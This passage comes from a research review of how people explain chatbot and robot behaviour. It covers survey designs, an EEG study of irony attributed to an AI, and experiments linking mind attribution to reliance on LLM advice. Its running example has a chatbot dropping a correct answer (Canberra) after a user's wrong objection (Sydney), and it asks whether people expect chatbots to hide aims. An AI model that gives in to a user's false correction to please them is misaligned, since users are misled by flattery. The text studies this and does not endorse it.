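In many of the iCub pairs, accepting one explanation means rejecting the other. If iCub leaned over because it lost its balance, it wasn't trying to cheat. But the three explanations of the Sydney answer could all be true. The company's training could have made the model sensitive to objections, this sensitivity could have made "Sydney" more probable, and "it wanted to avoid contradicting the user" could be a fair summary of the result. People who understand chatbots well may therefore accept all three, which a single slider can't record.

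Researchers could fix this by having people rate each explanation separately, much as *Human vs Humanoid* presented one description at a time. Suppose that Carla rates all three explanations at 80 out of 100 and David rates all three at 20. Both would probably choose 50 on a slider between any two explanations, which would hide their disagreement about all three. With separate ratings, researchers could also test whether, among people who accept the design-based explanation equally, those who also accept the mentalistic one are more likely to expect a hidden aim than those who reject it.

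One advantage of forcing people to choose is that they can't agree with everything. Some participants in any survey tend to say yes, and if they rated each explanation separately, they would look like Carla. Including a few clearly absurd explanations, such as that the chatbot's battery was low, would help to identify them.

### Asking people to explain in their own words

Researchers can ask participants for explanations instead of writing them. De Graaf and Malle (2019) did this with robots in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* and coded the answers. According to Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, the research so far suggests that people spontaneously explain robots with the same everyday psychology they use for humans.

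Thellman and de Graaf describe three levels at which such explanations can differ. The first is the mode of explanation, which depends on whether a person cites the agent's reasons, a cause that involves no reasons, the background that led the agent to have its reasons, or whatever made the action possible. The second is the type of explanation within a mode, such as beliefs or desires among the reasons. The third is wording. "Because it wanted to keep the user happy" and "to keep the user happy" give the same reason, but only the first contains a mental verb, so a search for words like "wanted" would miss the second.

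The background category is especially useful for chatbots. If a user writes that the chatbot wanted to please because the company had trained it to, a coder can record the training as the background to the desire, whereas a slider would put the two at opposite ends.

The coding scheme in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) has separate codes for causes in the agent, in the situation and in another person. It was designed for human behavior, so coders would need a rule for explanations that cite the chatbot's maker. No coding scheme can show whether a user who writes "wanted" means it literally. Datteri (2025) observes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few studies of human-robot interaction explicitly examine whether people believe that a robot's mind exists. The questionnaire could include a follow-up question about this.

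Free explanations can also distinguish between people whom the InStance Test would group together as mentalistic. Thellman and de Graaf report an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick the robot Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while Pepper looked away. Nineteen percent attributed the robot's behavior to a belief that the person was deceiving it. These participants were less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation over resources. Similarly, a user who says "It thought I was sure" credits a chatbot with a belief about the user's mind, which is more than a wish to help. That belief may also matter more to someone wondering what the chatbot could conceal.

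The most detailed numbers on free explanations come from research on cars. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above and showed seven to each of 54 people. After each one, participants described what a blue car did, explained why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, explained what influenced it, and said what would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated all the answers except the plain descriptions, judging, for instance, how much each was about the car's goals, desires or intentions. Gyevnar and colleagues relied on these lay ratings and did not systematically code the answers themselves.

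Of the 986 rated explanations, 719 (73%) combined at least two kinds, although each question asked for only one. This is strong evidence against forcing people to choose one. For example, a user might write of the Sydney answer that the chatbot "learned to be polite, so it didn't want to argue". This describes both what the chatbot learned and what it wanted, and both are useful to a researcher.

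Gyevnar and colleagues also found references to the car's goals or intentions in 138 of the 361 plain descriptions (38%), and conclude that people naturally take the intentional stance even when they only describe behavior. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from a search for phrases such as "wait to", "to let" and "have to", and someone can write that a car had to stop without attributing a goal to it. The participants had also just read the blue car's goal, such as leaving the highway by an exit.

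Half of the writers read about a "self-driving car" and the other half about a "car". Raters found about as much talk of goals in one group's explanations as in the other's, and Gyevnar and colleagues take this to mean that people describe autonomous vehicles in terms of beliefs and desires as readily as they do human drivers. But the word "car" doesn't refer to a driver, so the second group, like the first, may have been thinking about the vehicle. The rating questions also called the car self-driving for both groups. A chatbot study could make a cleaner comparison by explicitly telling one group that a human wrote the replies.

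### Varying the explanation while the behavior stays the same

People who explain a chatbot's behavior by its goals may also expect it to hide a goal, but a questionnaire can't show whether the explanation causes the expectation. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive different explanations of the same behavior.

Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a platform for experiments of this kind with robots. They have sample dialogues but no participant data. A simulated wheeled robot drives around a bookstore or a small house on a user's instructions, and a small language model, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, reports what the robot is doing in one of three styles, which they match to the intentional, design and physical stances. When sent to the shelf of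 wellness books, the robot says in the intentional style that it believes it knows where it is going. In the design style it explains the function of the movement, and in the physical style it prints a velocity command. They propose showing people a video of the robot either alone or with one of the three reports, and comparing the mental states people attribute to it.

The dialogues show that it is hard to keep the styles pure. When the user asks the robot using the third style about its goal, it answers that its goal is to arrive at the target location. Its technical reports also look wrong. The velocity command on the way to the wellness shelf contains the numbers −1.56 and −1.59, which are the shelf's coordinates. The language model apparently copied the destination into a command that should specify how fast to move. Participants would probably not notice the error, but they would be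 reacting to a false mechanistic explanation.

In live use, the explanatory style could affect the robot's behavior too, because the style is an input to the language model, which also selects the robot's actions. Pisaneschi and colleagues, however, say that the behavior stays constant. Researchers can make sure it does by recording one video and attaching all three reports to it.

A chatbot version would be simple. Everyone would read the same conversation about Canberra, followed by one of the three explanations from the sample item, and then say how likely they think it is that the chatbot has aims it doesn't disclose. If people who had read the mentalistic explanation gave higher answers, the explanation must have caused the difference. But this would show how people react to an explanation they are given, which they might never have thought of themselves.

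The three research groups also draw their lines in different places, as the sample item shows:

| Explanation of the Sydney answer | Marchesi and colleagues | Gyevnar and colleagues | Pisaneschi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted to avoid contradicting the user | mentalistic | teleological (about purposes) | agentive (about beliefs and intentions) |
| The company trained it to accept corrections | mechanistic | teleological, if read as a purpose | teleological |
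| The objection made "Sydney" more probable | mechanistic | mechanistic | mechanistic |

Gyevnar and colleagues define teleological explanations to include a thing's function as well as an agent's desires. A user who says that a chatbot is for helping people would count toward the "purpose" figure in a study like theirs but toward the "mechanistic" figure in an InStance-style test, so percentages from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

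### Asking people to predict the next answer

As in the InStance Test, people who choose or write an explanation don't have to predict anything. Hong and Roth asked for predictions, but they were studying whether a model's explanations are useful, not people's stances.

The 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it, and a follow-up question. They predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote down how they had made the prediction. They then repeated these steps while also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The study used 50 starting questions, each with seven follow-ups.

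Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The two-point gain could well be due to chance. No group saw the question twice without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may also come from the repetition. Still, the gap between confidence and accuracy is a reason to be careful about relying on what chatbots say about themselves. An explanation like "I wanted to help" could make a user feel that the Sydney answer makes sense without helping them predict the next one.

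Accuracy depended heavily on the follow-up question. When it changed only a word like "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time even without the explanation, often because they assumed GPT-4 would give the same answer again. When it overturned an assumption in the original question, they were right only 36% of the time without the explanation, which is worse than guessing, and 40% of the time with it.

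The written reasons contain some mentalistic language. One participant was unsure "whether the robot still thinks that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800". The instructions had called GPT-4 a robot, which may have affected how participants wrote about it. Hong and Roth did not classify the reasons as mentalistic or mechanistic, but other researchers could do so and check whether participants who gave mentalistic reasons predicted different answers from those who gave mechanistic ones.

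For that purpose, the follow-ups would have to be cases where the stances lead to different predictions. Suppose the user in the sample item starts a new conversation by telling the chatbot, "I'm practicing for a quiz, and I'll be grateful if you contradict me whenever I'm wrong." The chatbot answers Canberra, and the user again objects that it is Sydney. Someone who thinks the chatbot wants to please the user, and will act rationally on that desire, should predict that it will stick to Canberra, because contradicting the user is now the way to please them. Someone who thinks training has made it give in to any objection should predict that it will switch to Sydney. The computational explanation doesn't favor either prediction, since the request for contradiction could make "Canberra" more probable just as the objection makes "Sydney" more probable. Participants would therefore also have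 to explain their predictions.

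## An experiment on irony attributed to an AI

Suppose a friend tells you she ate fried chicken all day, and you answer, "You eat so healthily!" She will probably take this as a joke, because she assumes you heard her and know what fried chicken is. If she thought you had heard "salad", she would take it as a sincere compliment. To understand you, she has to work out what you believed and what you were trying to do.

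Irony is a useful test of the intentional stance because the listener has to consider the speaker's intention. In *What's behind a P600?*, Spotorno, Cheylus and colleagues (2013) describe two fishermen who catch nothing all day. One then says that the day has been really productive. His words don't express disappointment, so the other fisherman has to consider what he intends. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous note in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (2023) that an ironic speaker says something blatantly false and also conveys an attitude toward it.

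If a chatbot praises a day of fried chicken, a reader can take the remark as deliberate irony or as a mistake. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) tested which way people take such remarks in *When AI companions become witty*, which they later revised and retitled *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*. The researchers didn't rely on questionnaires alone, because people might say that an AI has intentions without processing its words that way, so they also recorded brain activity during reading.

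### The same replies under two labels

The final sample was 59 native Mandarin speakers aged 18 to 35. Rao and colleagues told 30 of them that the dialogues they would read were between two people, and told the other 29 that the dialogues were between a person and an AI companion developed in the lab. In fact, the researchers had scripted all the dialogues, and both groups read the same replies.

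Each participant read 160 short exchanges. In 40, the reply clashed with the remark before it, as in the fried chicken example. In another 40, the reply fitted because the first speaker had said something like "I ate vegetable salad all day today." The remaining 80 were neutral fillers. Twenty other people had rated the clashing replies 6.59 out of 7 for irony and the fitting ones 1.59.

The reply appeared one word at a time while 128 scalp electrodes recorded brain activity. The decisive word, such as "healthy", was the same after the chicken and the salad, so any difference in the brain response to it had to come from the context.

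After the recording, participants judged whether each reply fitted the remark before it. If it didn't, they chose one of three reasons: irony, politeness, or a failure to understand the first speaker. For ironic replies they also chose between sarcasm and humor.

### How readers explained the mismatches

| Reason chosen | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 634 (56.2%) | 842 (75.1%) |
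| Misunderstanding | 455 (40.3%) | 177 (15.8%) |
| Politeness | 40 (3.5%) | 102 (9.1%) |
| Total | 1,129 | 1,121 |

Irony was the most common explanation under both labels. But readers in the AI group each attributed about 16 replies to a misunderstanding, compared with about 6 in the human group. The differences for irony and misunderstanding were statistically significant, while the difference for politeness fell just short of significance (*p* = .058). When readers judged a reply ironic, the label had no detectable effect on whether they found it sarcastic or humorous.

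Readers attributed only about one in 28 of the AI's mismatched replies to politeness. This figure is relevant to hidden aims because someone who politely calls fried chicken healthy knowingly says something false to please the listener, without admitting it. Irony is a poor model for concealment because it succeeds only if the listener notices the speaker's intention. So even if readers had found the AI as ironic as a person, it wouldn't follow that they expected it to hide anything.

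Readers probably also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. In the pooled counts, the odds of choosing misunderstanding were 3.6 times as high for the AI as for the human. Rao and colleagues' statistical model, which compares typical readers while allowing for differences between individuals and between dialogues, gives a coefficient of 2.89, or odds about 18 times as high. The two figures usually differ this much when some people nearly always choose an answer and others hardly ever do. Some readers may therefore have treated the AI much like a person, while others thought it kept misunderstanding.

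### The two brain signals

The brain's electrical response to a single word is tiny and hard to distinguish from its other activity, so researchers average recordings over many words of the same kind. The P200 is a positive swing in voltage about 200 milliseconds after a word appears, and the P600 is another that comes several hundred milliseconds later. Researchers associate the P200 with early analysis of a word's meaning and the P600 with the extra work of revising an interpretation.

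Both signals, the P200 and the P600, tend to be larger for irony between people. Regel and Gunter (2017), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, had 40 German-speaking students read short stories that ended with a remark like "That's fantastic", after either a pleasant event or a small mishap such as a spilled cup of coffee. Ironic remarks produced a larger P200 and P600 than literal ones. Regel and Gunter think the P600 reflects the inferences a reader needs to get from the literal words to the intended meaning.

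In the 2025 version of their study, Rao and colleagues report these average increases from literal to ironic replies, in millionths of a volt:

| Signal | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| P200 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| P600 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

A third signal, the P300, which researchers associate with surprise and updating one's understanding, increased by a similar amount in both groups. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI group was no less engaged.

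### Why they call the stance partial

If people take the full intentional stance toward AI, Rao and colleagues expected both groups to find about the same amount of irony and to show similar brain responses. If people take it only to a limited extent, the AI group should find less irony and have a smaller P200 and P600. If they don't take it at all, the AI group should presumably treat nearly every mismatch as an error and show little sign of looking for an intended meaning.

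The results match the second prediction. Readers attributed irony to the AI, but less often than to humans, and their brain signals were weaker but still present. In 2013, Utsumi and colleagues had found that people rated ironic remarks from computers about as ironic and intentional as those from humans. Rao and colleagues suggest that people treated simple systems socially without much thought, but that more human-like systems make them consider whether the system really has intentions. They acknowledge that the two studies also differed in language, design and type of irony.

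### Misunderstanding is a mental state too

Rao and colleagues count "misunderstanding" as a mechanistic explanation, but it is hard to describe the misunderstanding in this experiment without mentioning a mind. If the AI took "fried chicken" for something healthy, it had a false belief about what the person ate, and its compliment makes sense given that belief. This explanation still uses the intentional stance, with one false belief, and Dennett explicitly allowed for false beliefs that have a special explanation.

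All three options are mentalistic, because irony and politeness both involve saying something false on purpose, and misunderstanding involves saying it by mistake. If irony and politeness are both counted as deliberate, readers considered 60% of the AI's mismatched replies deliberate, compared with 84% of the human's. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how many readers would have preferred to say that the program had matched "ate" and "all day" to a stock compliment, because that wasn't one of the options.

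Some readers may have chosen "misunderstanding" for lack of an option such as "the program produced an unsuitable sentence". Adding that fourth option would have separated them from readers who imagined a confused listener. The human group could have had the same option with "speaker" in place of "program", although few people would choose it.

Readers may also have had good reason to suspect a misunderstanding. In *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (2026), 300 people judged irony better overall than ten language models did. A reader who believes that AI often misses irony can consider the AI a rational agent and still expect it to make mistakes, as we might with a person new to a language.

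### What a smaller P600 could mean

The P600 doesn't directly measure whether readers attribute intent. Spotorno and colleagues list many things that make it larger, including grammatical errors, metaphors, indirect requests and nonsensical phrases like "the cat that fled from the mice". They conclude that it is hard to say what the signal does beyond marking some mismatch between words and message. In earlier work, Rao and colleagues found that grammatical errors produced a larger P600 when readers thought an AI had written them. They explained this by readers' high expectations of AI's grammar, not by readers attributing extra intentions to it.

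The sorting results could explain part of the difference for irony. The researchers removed clashing replies from the brain analysis if a participant thought that they fitted the context, but they kept those that a participant put down to a misunderstanding. The AI group's average therefore included more replies that the reader had not taken as ironic. Suppose that every reply sorted as irony increased the P600 equally and that the other replies didn't increase it at all. Then:

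increase per ironic reply = 0.78 / 0.751 ≈ 1.04

expected average for the AI group = 1.04 × 0.562 ≈ 0.58

The actual average was 0.34. On these assumptions, the different mix of replies accounts for a little under half of the gap between the groups. The rest would mean the AI's irony produced a weaker response even when readers recognized it. The response would be about 0.60 per ironic reply (0.34 / 0.562), compared with 1.04 for the human's. The assumptions are crude, because misunderstandings may also produce a P600 and participants sorted the replies only afterward. A comparison limited to replies that both groups called ironic would be better.

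The analyses of sincerity and trust create a more serious problem. Participants had rated how sincere and trustworthy they found AI chatbots in general. In the 2025 version, Rao and colleagues reported that people who considered AI more sincere had larger P200 and P600 responses to its irony. They took this to mean that people who see human-like qualities in AI process its words more as they would a person's.

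The revised version reports almost the same coefficients but describes the responses as smaller, which is correct because the coefficients are negative. The explanation is now that people who find AI sincere or trustworthy need less effort to understand what it means.

Either explanation might be true, but the second one undermines the main conclusion. In the comparison between labels, a smaller P600 is supposed to mean that readers attribute less intent to the AI, but among readers who trust AI, it is supposed to mean that they recover its intended meaning more easily. Researchers can't tell from a small P600 alone which of these happened. To find out, they would need to measure independently whether each reader thought a particular reply was intentional.

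### Fifty-nine people and over 100,000 readings

The sample is small for comparing two separate groups, and the statistics make the brain results look more certain than they are. The analysis treated each electrode's reading for each reply as a separate observation, which gives about 130,000 observations for the 29 people in the AI group. In the 2025 version, the main analysis accounted for differences between people in overall voltage but not in how strongly they respond to irony. If the strength of that response varies, a few people with unusual responses can produce a difference between the groups, and recording from more electrodes doesn't fix this.

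Some of the trust analyses did allow for this. In one of them, the standard error of the AI group's P600 increase was 0.52, which is larger than the increase of 0.34 itself. If the human group varied as much, then:

standard error of the difference ≈ √2 × 0.52 ≈ 0.74

*t* ≈ (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.74 ≈ 0.6

The same calculation for the P200 gives about 0.7. Both values are far below 2, so neither difference would be distinguishable from chance. This rough estimate suggests that showing that the AI label weakens these signals would require a much larger sample.

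The link between trust and the P600 also depends on whether the analysis allows for individual differences in the response to irony. The 2025 version allowed for them, and the link was not significant (*p* = .373). The revised version didn't, and the link was significant (*p* < .001), although the estimated effect was slightly smaller.

Rao and colleagues did not preregister the study, so they had not publicly committed to an analysis before seeing the data. They chose the time windows partly from the averaged recordings, and they changed the P600 window from 600–1,000 milliseconds in the first version to 450–900 in the revision. The sorting result is more reliable because it needs no time window and its analysis did account for how often each person chose each answer.

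The scripts could still have affected the sorting. Rao and colleagues mention that some replies may have sounded unnatural, and that readers may have been more reluctant to call a person confused than an AI. The researchers also didn't ask participants how familiar they were with AI or how clever they thought this one was.

### Expecting a different kind of speaker

People also adjust to human speakers, without doubting that those speakers have minds. Regel and Gunter describe an earlier experiment in which knowing a speaker's usual style changed the P200 response to that person's irony. According to *Impact of social knowledge about the speaker on irony understanding*, how far readers understand a speaker's ironic intent depends partly on whether they stereotype people in the speaker's occupation as sarcastic. The label "AI companion" may affect readers in the same way as the name of a profession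 they consider unsarcastic. Wu and Cai, two of the three researchers, suggest something similar in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, where they describe artificial agents as a new "demographic" group of speakers.

Other experiments also point to expectations. Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026), in *Who Wrote the Story?*, gave 38 Czech speakers two fairy tales, both by human authors, and told them that an AI had written one. Some sentences ended with a word that made no sense. Such words normally produce an N400, a negative swing in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after the word. The N400 was smaller in the story labeled as AI-written. The researchers think that people predict upcoming words less strongly when they believe an AI wrote the text. Readers don't need to work out anybody's intention to react to a nonsensical ending, so an AI label can weaken a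 brain response for reasons unrelated to the intentional stance.

The label doesn't weaken every response, however. In *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) showed 57 Mandarin speakers 90 puns that supposedly came from an AI or a human. The two groups found them about equally funny. The N400 was smaller for puns attributed to the AI, but a positive signal more than a second after the punchline was much larger. Rao and colleagues attribute this later signal to stronger emotional and evaluative processing, perhaps because readers hadn't expected an AI to manage such jokes. The pun and irony studies both started with 64 people, 28 of them men, with the same average age and age range. The participants may well be the same people, so the studies should not count as independent evidence.

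The irony paper also discusses a brain-scanning study that used unlabeled chats. In *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 people read eight chats with Google's chatbot Meena and eight with humans, and guess which were which. On average, they judged 4.7 of the eight chats in each group to be human, so they couldn't tell the two groups apart. Yet the researchers could use activity in two brain regions involved in thinking about other minds to distinguish the chats with 69% and 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For chats that readers had judged to be human, accuracy fell to 56% and 57%, which was still better than chance.

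This doesn't show that readers unconsciously detected a machine, because the texts were different. For example, Wei and colleagues found that people disagreed more about how agreeable the chatbot was than about how agreeable the humans were. A speaker whose personality is hard to judge might affect those regions whether or not it is a chatbot.

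## Experiments on how descriptions and mind attributions affect reliance

Allison Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos mentioned earlier, which present language models as machines, tools or companions, changed how much of a mind people attributed to the models. They also tested whether the videos changed reliance, meaning how often people adopted a model's answers in place of their own judgment. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported the first of their two experiments, and *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reported both a year later.

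### Three videos for three stances

The videos run for just under five minutes and share a narrator, an introduction and a passage about learning from data. The rest differs:

- The machine video, meant to match Dennett's physical stance, explains that a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and picks one of the most probable. After "My favorite summer activity is going to the", it may pick "beach" or "mountains".
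- The tool video, for the design stance, covers uses such as summarizing text and gives tips for writing requests.
- In the companion video, for the intentional stance, the narrator compares talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and calls language models "social and intelligent beings".

The videos match Dennett's stances only loosely. Like the research on attention heads, the machine video is closer to the design stance than the physical stance, since it contains no physics. The companion video hardly uses the intentional stance. Its narrator mostly describes the model as empathetic, compassionate and good company, and never predicts or explains a reply by what the model believes and wants.

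The machine video also uses mental language. The narrator explains that a mechanism called attention helps the model "pay attention" to clues in the text, and "paying attention" is one of the capacities that participants then rated. Because there was only one video per stance, it's impossible to separate the effect of a stance from the effect of its script or of the model's appearance, which was a robot in the companion video and a box in the other two.

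### Only the companion video changed the ratings

In November 2024, 470 U.S. adults with at most basic knowledge of AI took part. The researchers randomly assigned 116 of them to the machine video, 119 to the tool video, 117 to the companion video and 118 to no video. Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as reasoning, feeling tired and having intentions, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The 2025 version sorts these into three categories from an older study of how people think about minds:

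| Average rating | No video | Machine | Tool | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 3.37 |
| Mind (e.g. remembering) | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.55 | 5.05 |
| Heart (e.g. feeling embarrassed) | 2.48 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| Body (e.g. getting hungry) | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.00 |

The companion video raised the overall average by 0.48 points compared with no video. The machine group was 0.09 points below the no-video group, which could easily be chance. Each average has a standard error of 0.07, so:

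standard error of the difference = √(0.07² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.10

95% interval for the machine video's effect ≈ −0.09 ± 0.19, or about −0.28 to 0.10

Learning about the mechanism may therefore slightly reduce how much of a mind people see, but there is no good evidence that it does. Nearly all of the 0.57 gap between the machine and companion groups comes from the companion video. Without the no-video group, that gap might have looked like proof that learning about the mechanism had this effect.

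The body ratings were already close to 1, so the machine video could hardly lower them, but the mind ratings could have fallen a lot. Perhaps these participants already thought of language models as machines, or the talk of "attention" canceled out some of the effect. The robot lecture described earlier also did not make people more mechanistic, and their mentalistic scores rose.

In the 2026 version, the team regrouped the same ratings by which ones tended to rise and fall together. The companion group rated cognitive capacities at 5.00, compared with 4.47 for the other three groups combined, and emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. The team detected no effect on physiological capacities (1.14 and 1.12). The companion group's overall average fell from 3.37 to 2.76, even though the underlying answers were the same, because the average counts each category equally and almost everyone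 rated the new physiological category close to 1.

Neither version gives a standardized effect size, but the published standard errors imply that the companion video raised people's averages by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations compared with no video, depending on the grouping. That is a moderate effect for a single video, but weaker messages may have no effect. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people news stories with either human-like or computational metaphors for language models. The choice of metaphor, which is much subtler than calling the models intelligent beings, had no effect on the mental capacities people attributed to them.

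### "Having intentions"

The rating for "having intentions" is the closest to the intentional stance. Both versions show it only on a chart, without stating the average. Chen, Kim and colleagues list it among the capacities that the companion video affected but did not mention. They counted five capacities that the video did mention, such as knowing things and having a personality. Ratings of those five averaged 5.12 in the companion group and 4.13 in the no-video group. Ratings of the other 35 averaged 3.05 and 2.66, a smaller but still reliable difference.

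The video probably does include intentions, though. The narrator's imaginary friend "wants to know you even better", and each AI companion can have its own preferences. Viewers need to infer very little to conclude that such a companion has intentions.

Another problem is that the instructions asked people who had watched a video to base their ratings on their prior experience "and what you just learned in the video". A participant who didn't believe the companion video could still have given higher ratings by following this instruction. So we can't tell how much of the effect came from participants changing their minds and how much came from them reporting what the narrator said.

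The 2026 version classifies intentions as emotional capacities, along with free will, thoughts, beliefs and self-awareness. In August 2025, a new sample gave these five capacities an average rating of 2.19, and gave five cognitive capacities, including knowing and remembering things, an average of 5.22. People seem willing to say that a language model knows things but reluctant to say that it has beliefs and intentions. This is odd on Dennett's account, because if we can treat something as knowing a fact, we can also treat it as believing that fact. Participants probably took "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions, such as political or religious ones.

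### Does the video change whose answer people give?

The August 2025 sample had 604 people, again randomly assigned to one of the three videos or to none. The effect of the videos on mind ratings did not differ detectably from that in the first experiment. This time, participants also answered eight obscure factual questions, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. For each question, they read an answer from "Theta", a fictitious language model, with an explanation of about 100 words. The researchers prepared these texts with GPT-4o.

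Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with an explanation that contradicted them. One answer was that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but according to its explanation, Jamaica has completely banned diving there.

Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75.8% of the time without a video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. These differences are well within what chance would produce. Agreement is also a rough measure of reliance, because the questions had only two possible answers and participants gave no answer of their own beforehand, so some would have agreed with Theta anyway.

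The machine video did lower agreement when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. The machine group agreed with 87% and 57%, so the other three groups must have averaged about 64% on the inconsistent ones. The researchers had preregistered this comparison, and the difference between groups was statistically significant (*p* = .012). They suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

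If so, a simple explanation is that the machine video taught viewers something useful. Someone who knows that a model picks one probable word after another can easily imagine it contradicting itself. The vigilance probably didn't come from seeing less of a mind, since the video had no detectable effect on mind ratings. It's also unclear whether the vigilance helped anyone, because Theta's consistent and inconsistent answers were right equally often, and participants' own accuracy was 45% for both.

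People who rated language models' cognitive capacities higher were more likely to agree with Theta. Each additional point on the seven-point scale went with an increase of 0.163 in the log-odds of agreeing, or about the difference between 75% and 78% agreement. Ratings of the emotional capacities, which include intentions, did not reliably predict agreement.

This suggests a way to interpret the null result for the companion video. Suppose that higher cognitive ratings really do cause more agreement, and by as much as the correlation suggests. The companion video raises those ratings by about half a point, so:

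expected change in log-odds = 0.5 × 0.163 ≈ 0.08

expected agreement ≈ 77.3%, up from 75.8% without a video

An increase of 1.5 percentage points is far too small for this experiment to detect, because each group's average is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. The null result is evidence against a large effect of the companion video on reliance, but it can't show that mind attributions have no effect.

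### Intelligence and feeling predict opposite things

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested reliance more directly by measuring whether people changed their answers after seeing another answer. The participants were 410 U.S. adults, recruited to match the census by age and gender. In each of 40 rounds, they chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could switch. The choices shown actually came from participants in an earlier study, so they were about as accurate as the new participants' first answers (62.5% compared with 62.7%).

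The advice conflicted with the first answer in 39% of rounds, and participants then switched 58% of the time. This didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

Before or after this task, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Neither list included "having intentions", although planning and deciding come close.

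People who gave higher ratings for intelligence switched to ChatGPT's answer more often, and people who gave higher ratings for experience switched less often. Writing *I* for a person's intelligence rating and *E* for their experience rating, the preregistered analysis gives this equation for the percentage of conflicts in which they switched:

switching = constant + 0.31*I* − 1.04*E* + 0.01*I* × *E*

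At first sight, experience seems to matter more than three times as much as intelligence. But −1.04 is the slope for somebody who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, assuming that the researchers entered the ratings as they were, without first subtracting the average. At average ratings, the slopes are:

for intelligence: 0.31 + 0.01 × 12 ≈ 0.43

for experience: −1.04 + 0.01 × 59 ≈ −0.45

A 10-point higher intelligence rating goes with about 4 more switches per 100 conflicts, and a 10-point higher experience rating goes with 4 or 5 fewer. These figures are rough because the published interaction coefficient, 0.01, is rounded and not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the intelligence link (*p* < .001) than for the experience link (*p* = .042).

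Colombatto and colleagues think people may take knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, and expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased. That sounds plausible for questions about populations, but they point out that people seeking advice about relationships or mental health might be more willing to listen to an AI they think can feel emotion.

In a separate question, participants rated how likely it was that ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and 43% chose the lowest possible rating. When Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked the same question in July 2023, 33% chose that rating. In the newer study, consciousness ratings had a weak negative correlation with switching (*r* = −0.10). A Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether there was any correlation, but it found strong evidence against a positive one.

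However, people who gave higher consciousness ratings said they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general (*r* = 0.25). Studies that only ask people how much they trust a chatbot may therefore be wrong about whether those who see it as more conscious rely on it more or less. In Chen's first experiment, which also measured self-reported trust, the companion group trusted language models' output less than the tool group did (4.31 and 4.77 out of 7), though neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video.

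### Why these correlations don't show that a stance causes trust

Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year and found its answers mostly right will probably rate its intelligence highly, and will also switch to its answer when it differs from hers about Colombia and Germany. Her good experience explains both. If we persuaded her that ChatGPT has no intelligence, only a very reliable procedure for producing answers, she might still switch just as often.

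The negative link, too, may have a common cause. More frequent users of social AI apps such as Replika gave higher consciousness ratings and switched less often. Something about these users, or their experience with AI in those apps, could explain why people who attributed feelings to ChatGPT followed its advice about populations less often.

Reliance could also cause attribution, if people who often follow a chatbot's advice come to think of it as intelligent. The study gives limited evidence on this. Intelligence ratings were about the same whether people gave them before or after the task (58 and 60), so 40 rounds of advice made little difference, though months of daily use might make more.

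The ratings are also hard to interpret. Saying that ChatGPT is good at "knowing" is nearly the same as saying that its answers are right, so it's not surprising that people who say so accept more of its answers. A person can say this and still explain everything ChatGPT does by its training. People can also rate its memory or communication highly without treating it as an agent with goals, just as many people would say that a phone has a good memory.

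Randomly assigning people to different descriptions, as Chen and colleagues did, solves the first two problems but not this one. A video that makes people think a model is intelligent may also make them think it's accurate, and then we can't tell which belief changes their behavior. The experiment suggested earlier, in which groups get different explanations of the same conversation, would avoid this problem if every group also got the same facts about the model's accuracy.

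### Exposure and individual differences

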